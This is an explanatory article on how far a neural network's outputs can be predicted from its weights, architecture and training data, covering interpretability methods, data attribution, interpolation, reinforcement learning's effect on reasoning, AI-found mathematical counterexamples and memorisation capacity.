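# How far a neural network's outputs can be predicted from its weights and training data

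## What does it mean to predict a network's outputs?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or text converted to numbers, into an output through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. The function is usually written f(x; w), where x is the input and w is all the weights together. The architecture specifies how many steps there are, their order, and which numbers are multiplied together. Engineers choose the architecture, and a training procedure finds the weights, of which a large model has billions.

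Training is a search for weights w that make the network do well on examples, usually starting from random values. At each step, a computer runs the network on a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to reduce the loss. The simplest form of the update is w_new = w_old − η·g, where g is the gradient of the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The engineers stop after enough steps and keep the last w. This doesn't require anyone to know how the resulting function works, and usually nobody does. Theorists treat the examples as draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. Inputs that resemble the examples are called in-distribution, and inputs that differ from them systematically are called out-of-distribution.

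### A forward pass by hand

A forward pass is one run of a network's calculation from input to output. For example, a network small enough to run on paper might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the weights give h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and the output y = h₁ + h₂. For the input (3, 1), the weighted sums are 2 and −2, so h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 and y = 2. The intermediate values h₁ and h₂ are the network's activations on that input.

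A few more runs suggest that this network computes the distance between its two inputs, and inspecting the weights proves it. Someone who knows this no longer needs to run the network. If both inputs are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a line of calculus shows that the average output is 1/3 and that the output exceeds 0.999 one time in a million. Without this knowledge, a person would have to sample (run the network on randomly drawn inputs), and would need about a million runs to expect even one output that high.

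Suppose the training examples were (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with correct outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0. The distance network gets all four right. So does a network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂. On the input (3, 1), the distance network outputs 2 and the second network outputs −2, and the four examples give no reason to prefer either answer.

A language model is the same kind of object but much larger. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a score for every token in its vocabulary, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again, so a reply of five hundred tokens takes five hundred forward passes. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, a setting known as temperature 0, the same prompt always gives the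 same reply. At higher temperatures, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the weights determine the probabilities but not the text itself. Since each token feeds into every later pass, one different draw early on can change the rest of the reply.

### Why predict what one can run?

A network's architecture and weights together fully specify its behaviour on every possible input, as Atkinson points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (2024). Anyone who has both can obtain any single output by running the model, so it may seem odd that prediction is a problem. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat it as a paradox peculiar to this field that researchers still don't understand networks even though they know every weight exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly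 and can intervene anywhere in the calculation.

A method of prediction therefore has to improve on running the model. It does so if it takes less computation, covers inputs that nobody has tried, or gives an answer before the training or deployment that would otherwise reveal the outputs.

Knowing how a network produces its outputs could greatly reduce the number of runs needed to predict them. *Competing with sampling*, which sets out the programme of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, gives an example in which a detector flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold at once. Each condition holds for one input in a million, independently of the others, so a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸, and finding this out by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions and their independence can estimate each probability separately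 and multiply them, using about three million runs in all. The multiplication relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the multiplied estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

Running a model also shows its outputs only on inputs that someone has thought to try, and these may not include the inputs that matter. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that no finite set of tests captures behaviour that appears only in circumstances the testers did not foresee.

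### Determined, bounded, predictable

"Determined by", "bounded by" and "predictable from" are easy to run together, and a good deal of argument about neural networks does so.

A set of facts determines an output if it leaves only one possible value. A network's weights, architecture and input determine its output, apart from rounding differences between machines. The training examples alone do not, as the two small networks show, but they do determine the weights, and therefore the outputs, when combined with everything else about the training run (the architecture, the initial random weights, the order of the batches, the learning rate).

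Facts bound an output when they rule some values out. The distance network cannot output a negative number, because ReLU never produces one and both output weights are positive. A language model with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens cannot produce a token outside it, but knowing this barely helps predict which token it will produce.

A network's output is predictable from a set of facts if a procedure given those facts and a stated amount of computation can produce the output to within a stated error. Even when the facts fully determine the output, there may be no way to predict it with less computation than running the network takes, and hardness theorems make this precise for some classes of network. Some quantities can also be predicted when the known facts don't determine them. For example, the mean of a thousand throws of a fair die will almost certainly be close to 3.5, although nobody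 can predict each throw. Similarly, training on the same data from a new random start yields a different network, but the average output over many starts may be quite predictable.

An experiment by Atkinson shows that what a network does can be hard to predict from its weights, even though the weights determine it completely. Atkinson took an image classifier with 1.2 million weights and, 60,000 times, scrambled about 400,000 of them and retrained it to recognise one kind of object out of a thousand. A second network, roughly three hundred times larger, then had to name the object from the retrained weights alone. The right answer was among its ten best guesses 47% of the time. Part of the difficulty is that many lists of weights give the same function. Swapping the two hidden units of the distance network, along with their connections, changes no output, and a layer of ten units allows 3.6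 million such orderings. Once Atkinson added reshuffled copies of the classifiers to the training set, the first guess was right 71.3% of the time. But on classifiers trained to recognise two kinds of object, both kinds were among the ten best guesses in only 8.1% of cases, which is well above chance but still poor.

Philosophers discuss this gap as opacity. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* quotes Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, on which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque when they cannot tell how its weights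 came from its training data. Søgaard argues that size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque but not training-opaque. No reader can follow a decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules, once it has a million branches, but each number in it is still a simple statistic of the data.

These definitions concern why a network gives an output, but one can often predict the output without knowing why. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its track record arguably justifies believing that its next answer will be at least nearly right, although even computer scientists struggle to explain why such systems produce their outputs. An opaque network's accuracy can therefore be predictable, at least for proteins like those in its track record.

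### Five targets and their scores

The simplest kind of prediction is of the network's output for a single input. Its error is the distance between the predicted and actual outputs or, for text, the share of tokens predicted incorrectly. Since running the network once gives the answer, such predictions are mostly useful when the output is dangerous to produce or takes a lot of compute.

A second target is the network's average output over some distribution of inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as estimating a particular network's mean output over random inputs, given its weights, and scores the estimate by its mean squared error for a given amount of computation. The baseline is sampling, whose squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so each further decimal place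 requires a hundred times as many runs. A mechanistic estimate is instead deduced from the network's weights and structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes such an estimate as made without running the model even once.

Rare outputs need separate treatment because sampling usually misses them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the target as the probability that an input from a specified distribution leads to an output with a specified property. When that probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n runs almost always contains no such output, so the estimate is zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Squared error is also a poor measure of accuracy here. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, the squared error is only about 10⁻²⁰, though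 the estimate is wrong by ninety orders of magnitude. Wu and Hilton instead use the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. This loss depends only on the ratio p/q and is about 206 in this example. It also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, with a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

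Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs matters most for safety, and it is probably the hardest kind of prediction to score, because the forecaster has to commit before seeing the inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) proposes it as a general test for interpretations of networks, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures on such inputs as still a significant challenge. When the forecast is a ranking, such as a ranking of inputs by how likely the model is to misbehave on them, the usual score is AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one (Google, *ROC and AUC*). A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. If misbehaviour is rare enough, a forecast with a high AUC-ROC can still produce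 many false alarms for every true one.

The remaining target is how an output would change if the network had trained on different data, for example without a particular thousand examples. *Datamodels* (2022) framed this as predicting a network's outputs from the list of examples in its training set. The standard measure is now the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, retrain the network on each several times with different random seeds, and check whether the prediction method ranks the subsets correctly by their effect on a given output. The score is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated, −1 if reversed), averaged over many test inputs. A hundred subsets with five seeds each require five hundred training runs, so the score is practical only for small models.

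This score checks only the order of the forecast changes, so forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 count as perfect when the real changes were 10, 200 and 3,000. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes this limitation of rank correlation. Noise in the retrained outputs also lowers the score. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) estimated that for a small image classifier, the random seed typically contributed 3.43 times as much variance to an output as the choice of training subset did. By their formula for ordinary correlation, even a perfect forecast of the average outcome would then have a correlation of only about 0.77 with averages over five seeds. The ratios were much lower for two language tasks, at 0.19 and 0.39.

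### The main methods

Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use weights or activations. In circuit analysis, a white-box method, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of components that carries out a particular behaviour. They do this by removing or neutralising components (ablation) and checking how the output changes. Removing h₂ from the distance network leaves the output correct when x₁ is the larger input and makes it zero otherwise, so h₂ handles the cases where x₂ is larger. A researcher who tested only inputs with x₁ larger would wrongly conclude that h₂ does nothing. An explanation is faithful if it matches the network's computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where only the outputs agree, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps agree too.

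In probing, researchers train a small classifier, the probe, to recover some property from a network's activations. Success shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, which is why Sharkey and colleagues classify probes as detectors of correlation. For example, a probe could recover which input is larger from the distance network's activations, even though the final addition removes that information.

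Single neurons in real networks tend to react to several unrelated things, a problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to address. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can store more features (directions in its activations that stand for some property) than it has neurons, as long as few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. Both probes and sparse autoencoders depend on the data that researchers run through the model, so, Atkinson warns, they can miss behaviour that only a very rare combination of inputs triggers.

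Data attribution predicts a network's outputs from its training data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) defines the goal as a function that is quick to compute and approximates what retraining on a different dataset would give. Many such methods use the influence function, which measures how an output would shift if a training example counted very slightly more or less. They then extrapolate linearly to estimate the effect of removing whole examples. If the random seed varies between training runs, no method can remove all the error, because the data can at best predict the average output across runs. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the seed when they want to predict a particular network.

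## Do the training data set limits on what a network can output?

People often say that a neural network cannot go beyond its training distribution. This can mean four things, and the evidence differs for each: the network only produces outputs like those in its data (support), it works only on inputs between its training examples (interpolation), its outputs contain nothing that wasn't already in the data (information), or it can't do a task better than it is done in its examples (skill).

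### Support

A network can output values outside the range of the correct outputs in its training examples. The two small networks described earlier output 2 and −2 on the input (3, 1), although the correct outputs in their training examples were all 0 or 1.

A language model can produce almost any text. The standard formula for turning its token scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities is the softmax, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Since exp(z) is always positive, every token has some probability at every step, and so does every string of tokens, whether or not anything like it appeared in training. In practice, computers round the smallest probabilities to zero, and software often discards unlikely tokens before drawing the next one. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, for instance, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew only from the most likely tokens that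 together made up 95% of the probability.

A positive probability may still be far too small to matter. A program that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce any given 100-token proof about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. Yue and colleagues make the same point about random tokens, so they ask what a model produces within a practical number of attempts.

### Interpolation

The convex hull of a set of points in a plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them, and the same idea applies in any number of dimensions. For the four training examples of the small networks, the hull is a square with sides of length 1. The input (0.5, 0.2) is inside it, and (3, 1) is well outside. By the usual geometric definition, a network interpolates on inputs inside the hull of its training data and extrapolates on all others.

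Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that on this definition networks nearly always extrapolate. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of N earlier ones if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly falls outside if N is below it. With 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. An image of a handwritten digit in the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, which would put the threshold near 10¹¹⁵. The threshold is so high because a new point is outside the hull if it sticks out in even one direction, and there are a great many directions.

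Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, which are not spread evenly through a ball. They used the 512 features that an image classifier computes for each photograph in ImageNet, a large collection. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. This dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. New points also tend to fall outside the hull when the data vary along a single curve, if that curve bends through many dimensions.

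Image classifiers do well on test images, so being outside the hull can't be much of an obstacle. But the test images may still be close to the training data. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) put the extent of extrapolation for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at about 27% of the hull's diameter. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the result for hidden layers, finding that most test points lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer. The paper also found that measures of closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. These findings are consistent with a weaker version of the interpolation claim, that performance tends to fall with distance from the training data. This version sets no sharp boundary, and someone has to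 choose the measure of distance.

### Images built from pieces of the training data

The strongest case that training data limit a network's outputs comes from image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Software gradually adds noise to the training images, and the network learns the score, which is the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. To generate a new image, the software starts with pure noise and changes it step by step in the directions the network gives.

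A network that learned this task perfectly would be useless, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain. For a finite training set, the ideal score is

s_t(φ) = 1/(1 − ᾱ_t) · Σ (√ᾱ_t φ′ − φ) W_t(φ′|φ),

where φ is the current noisy image, the sum runs over all training images φ′, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. The weight W_t is the probability that φ began as the training image φ′. Each training image therefore pulls φ towards a dimmed copy of itself, in proportion to its weight. As φ gets closer to one of them, that image's weight grows and it pulls harder, until φ lands on it. The perfect model can only reproduce its training images.

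Real diffusion models produce new images, so they must fall short of the ideal score. Kamb and Ganguli trace the shortfall to two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The first is locality, which means that the change to a pixel depends only on a patch of pixels around it. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way, so the network processes a patch the same way wherever it is in the image. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible score under these two constraints. It has the same form as the ideal score but compares patches instead of whole images. Each pixel moves towards the central pixels of the training patches that best match its surroundings, from any position in any training image. Distant parts of a picture can therefore follow different training images, which produces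 a mosaic.

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The ideal model could only output those two images. The local model can output any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide are allowed, for example, but stripes one pixel wide are not. The number of permitted patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image, but none contains grey. In general, they prove that when the process converges, every pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that most closely matches the patch around it. The training images therefore tightly limit what this idealised model can output, even though a whole output may look nothing like any of them.

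To test the theory, they gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. For the type of network the formula matched best, the median r², the share of variation in pixel values that the prediction accounts for, was 0.94 on MNIST and 0.96 on CelebA, a set of face photographs. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Extra legs appear because, late in the process, each pixel responds only to others within about five pixels, so distant parts of the image turn into legs regardless of how many there already are.

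This is a prediction of single outputs, which is rare. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the emerging theory as concerned with coarse averages. However, the prediction requires more than the training images and architecture, because Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size, which shrinks during generation, on the trained networks. The formula also seems unlikely to save computation compared with running the network, since on CIFAR-10 it compares each pixel's surroundings with up to about 51 million training patches at every step. A 2026 follow-up from physics, *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory*, looks for a simpler account in which the training data enter only through a few parameters.

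The formula fits less well for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets each part of an image draw on every other part and so violates locality. On 100 images from such a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² was 0.77, well above the 0.48 for the theory of perfect memorisation. But these networks often produce a recognisable object where the formula predicts an incoherent mosaic. Since most language models also use attention, the tight bound probably doesn't apply to them.

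### Information

Training is a calculation, so a network's outputs can contain only information that came from the training data, the code, the random numbers or the prompt. This limit matters most for plain facts. A model can't give the result of an election held after its training unless the prompt includes it or a guess happens to be right.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) shows that training that seems to add facts to a model can instead just make facts it already contains easier to recall. It compared models before and after training that rewarded correct answers to factual questions. The trained models recalled many more answers within a few attempts, but their lead over the original models narrowed as the number of attempts rose to 256. Most of the facts were apparently already in the original models, but their probabilities were too low for them to come up often.

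In mathematics, the limit set by training data rules out almost nothing. A short program that lists every valid proof in order of length contains very little information, and it will eventually print a proof of every provable theorem. But it can't reach an interesting proof within the lifetime of the universe.

### Skill

A model can outperform everyone whose work it trained on. *Transcendence* (2024) reports chess models that played better than the players who produced their training games, as long as moves were sampled at low temperature. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the rest split among many worse ones. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 40%, and at temperature 0 it plays that move every time. Low-temperature sampling removes errors that differ from player to player, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them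 share. *Transcendence* describes the effect as denoising and doesn't claim that the models show new abstract reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives evidence on the other side. It tests chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, using language models trained from scratch in an artificial environment. This setup allowed exact control over how the test questions differed from the training data in task, length and format. The reasoning proved brittle on questions outside the training distribution. This is good evidence about models with narrow training data, but it is harder to apply to large commercial models, because nobody can easily say which problems lie outside a training set that covers much of the internet.

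### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The main dispute about skill concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model, usually a base model that has learned only to predict text, attempts mathematics or programming problems many times. Software checks the answers, and each update makes the successful attempts more likely. This raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

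To test whether further training lets a model solve more problems, researchers usually measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. So if a base model matches its further-trained version at large k, the base model could already solve as many problems, but on a smaller share of attempts.

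Yue and colleagues compared several families of models before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In their own training run, accuracy on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model scored higher than its base model at every k.

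*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that base models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, which inflates their pass@k, and proposes counting an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found that, of 25 hard school-level problems the base model answered correctly, 24 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. They also saw the same pass@k pattern in programming, where a lucky guess will almost never pass all the tests. The objection therefore weakens their result on harder mathematics but doesn't fully account for it.

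In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a mechanism that would produce such a ceiling. A common algorithm samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives attempt i the advantage (rᵢ − r̄)/(σ + ε), where rᵢ is its reward (1 or 0), r̄ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant. The advantage determines how strongly the update favours that attempt. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. To avoid this, Cai and colleagues added teacher-written solutions to about twenty problems near the edge of the model's ability in each of three rounds. Across five models, average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. Though few, the teacher's solutions came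 from outside the model, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can pass the ceiling.

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning can lead a model to new solutions comes from ProRL (short for prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, summarises the argument, which is that models can discover such solutions if they train for long enough on unfamiliar kinds of task. The review concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a base model already does well and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what the model can do.

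Work from later in 2026 goes both ways. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* took 29 school-level problems that a small model solved only after a short period of reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* used 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, and also tested a hybrid in which the trained model's choices replaced a few of the base model's tokens. These are the percentages of problems solved for one of its two pairs of models:

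| Attempts per problem | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The base model matches the trained model at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the hybrid outperforms both, possibly because it combines the trained model's better decisions with the base model's greater variety. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, likewise found that reinforcement learning makes a model able to solve some new problems but unable to solve others it could solve before, with the losses larger overall.

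*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the clearest gain, on writing formal specifications for programs. After 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning had solved 96.3% and its starting model 85.7%. The reinforcement-trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model never did, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The starting model had already learned from worked examples of the task, so it wasn't a raw base model. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the better model had few problems left to solve.

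What reinforcement learning can teach a model may also depend on the model's earlier training data. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with problems that chain several algebra exercises together. When the earlier data included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. When the data included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do each exercise separately. This result conflicts with an earlier finding by Yuan and colleagues that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

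Part of the disagreement is about k, the number of attempts the model gets. A solution that a base model produces with a probability of one in a million will probably seem to be missing after 256 attempts, but will almost certainly appear within ten million. Short training runs seem mostly to sharpen the base model. *AuXSpec* shows that the practical gain can still be large, because its starting model would have needed far more attempts to match the trained one, if it ever did.

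### New mathematics in 2026

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A carefully scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives more than n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose and had no special training in mathematics.

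The grid can be treated as a set of Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems and let their complexity grow without limit. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain that mathematicians already had most of the tools, including a way to build infinite towers of suitable number systems. Letting the complexity grow was new for this problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*).

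Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, suggests measuring how far such a proof lies from what experts know by finding the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, though it is worth more than one bit here because most experts believed Erdős. It seems to Gowers that the full series would be fairly short. He also expected AI to solve many problems soon that would be harder to explain away like this.

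The second result came in July, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with the company's model Claude Fable. The conjecture, open since 1939, concerns polynomial maps from n complex numbers to n complex numbers. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a non-zero constant, the map is reversible in a small region around every point, and the conjecture was that the whole map is then reversible too. As Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the counterexample's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so it is not reversible.

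Anyone can check this counterexample quickly, but finding it is hard. Tao counts 1,299 equations that must hold for a map of this degree to have a constant determinant, while a typical polynomial of the same degree has 120 degrees of freedom, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the example with a proof checker. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, has since constructed others in every higher dimension.

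These results refute the strong version of the skill claim. No training document contained either counterexample, and in the unit distance case the prevailing expert opinion was wrong. A weaker version is still consistent with the unit distance proof, since most of the proof's ingredients were already in the literature.

The limit on information also still holds. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) reports asking Claude, a couple of days after Alpöge's announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the Jacobian conjecture before its refutation. Claude replied that the conjecture was still open and that nobody had found a counterexample. A model can work out a counterexample from the rules of algebra, but it can't work out from those rules that somebody has found one.

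Neither result settles the dispute over reinforcement learning. That would take a count of how often the corresponding base models find the same counterexamples.

### When a model trains on its own attempts

The phrase "training distribution" makes most sense when someone collects the examples before training the network. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples, and each update to the weights changes which examples come next. At first this favours what the model already does. With eight attempts per problem, as in Yue and colleagues' training runs, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces no success in 92% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. But training on easier problems may raise the success rate on harder ones, so that the model begins to learn from them too. After enough rounds, the model could find solutions that its base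 model would practically never have produced.

A model can produce outputs outside the training distribution if that means the distribution of the original text, as the counterexamples show. If the term also covers the attempts that the model trained on, the claim that the model stays within the distribution is nearly empty, because the model's own outputs make up much of it. Each right-or-wrong verdict from the checker also carries up to one bit of information, which may not have been in the text. Predicting such a model's outputs from its training data, including by data attribution, therefore requires the text plus the attempts and verdicts, which don't exist until training is under way.

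## What limits do the architecture and hardware set?

A network's size and layout limit how much it can store and how many calculation steps it can carry out in sequence. These limits rule out some outputs regardless of the hardware. Rounding by the hardware rules out almost no outputs, but it can make it much harder to predict which of the possible outputs will appear.

### Storage

A network with P weights of 16 bits each can hold at most 16P bits of information, because there are only 2^(16P) ways to set the weights. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how close training comes to this limit. They trained language models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern to learn, so a model can only memorise it. If a trained model gives a sequence the probability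 p, a compression program that uses the model can store the sequence in −log₂ p bits, so the model has memorised the other 704 + log₂ p bits.

The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For example, a model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits stored no data. Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, since training may not find the weights that store the most.

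Other experiments give lower figures. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on random facts with the same form as "Paris is the capital of France". They required perfect recall and showed each fact up to 40,000 times. For their six largest datasets, the smallest networks that succeeded stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight. They cite an earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li, which found about 2 bits per weight with 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit with 100.

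Basareh and colleagues also found that the width of the network had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This is consistent with a fixed number of bits per weight, because each person or place in their data has its own row of weights in a lookup table, which grows with the dataset. In the largest network, this table held 99% of the weights.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits. One model of this size was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 500 tokens for every bit it could store. It therefore can't recall most of its training text word for word, but we can't work out from this limit alone which passages it can recall.

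Capacity can also help to predict averages. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for how well an observer could tell, from a model's loss on a text, whether the text was in its training data. The formula uses only the model's capacity and the size of the dataset. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, they then chose three dataset sizes at which the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 (0.5 is guessing). The actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For a model with about 125 million weights, the middle prediction was further off, with a predicted score of 0.75 and an actual score of 0.66. Conversely, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates how many weights a closed model has from the facts it can recall.

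### The depth of one forward pass

A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. A longer input adds work to each layer but adds no layers, so the number of steps the transformer can perform in sequence stays the same.

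Theorists determine what this rules out by comparing transformers with circuits made of simple gates. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and checks whether the count reaches a set number. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A computer with enough processors could solve these problems in a constant number of parallel steps.

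*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one forward pass if the numbers inside it have O(log n) bits for an input of n tokens, just enough to point to any position in the input. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual argument, which replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. The hardest part to replace is the averaging in attention, which threshold gates can do in a fixed number of layers. Because the network also has a fixed number of layers, the combined circuit has a fixed depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

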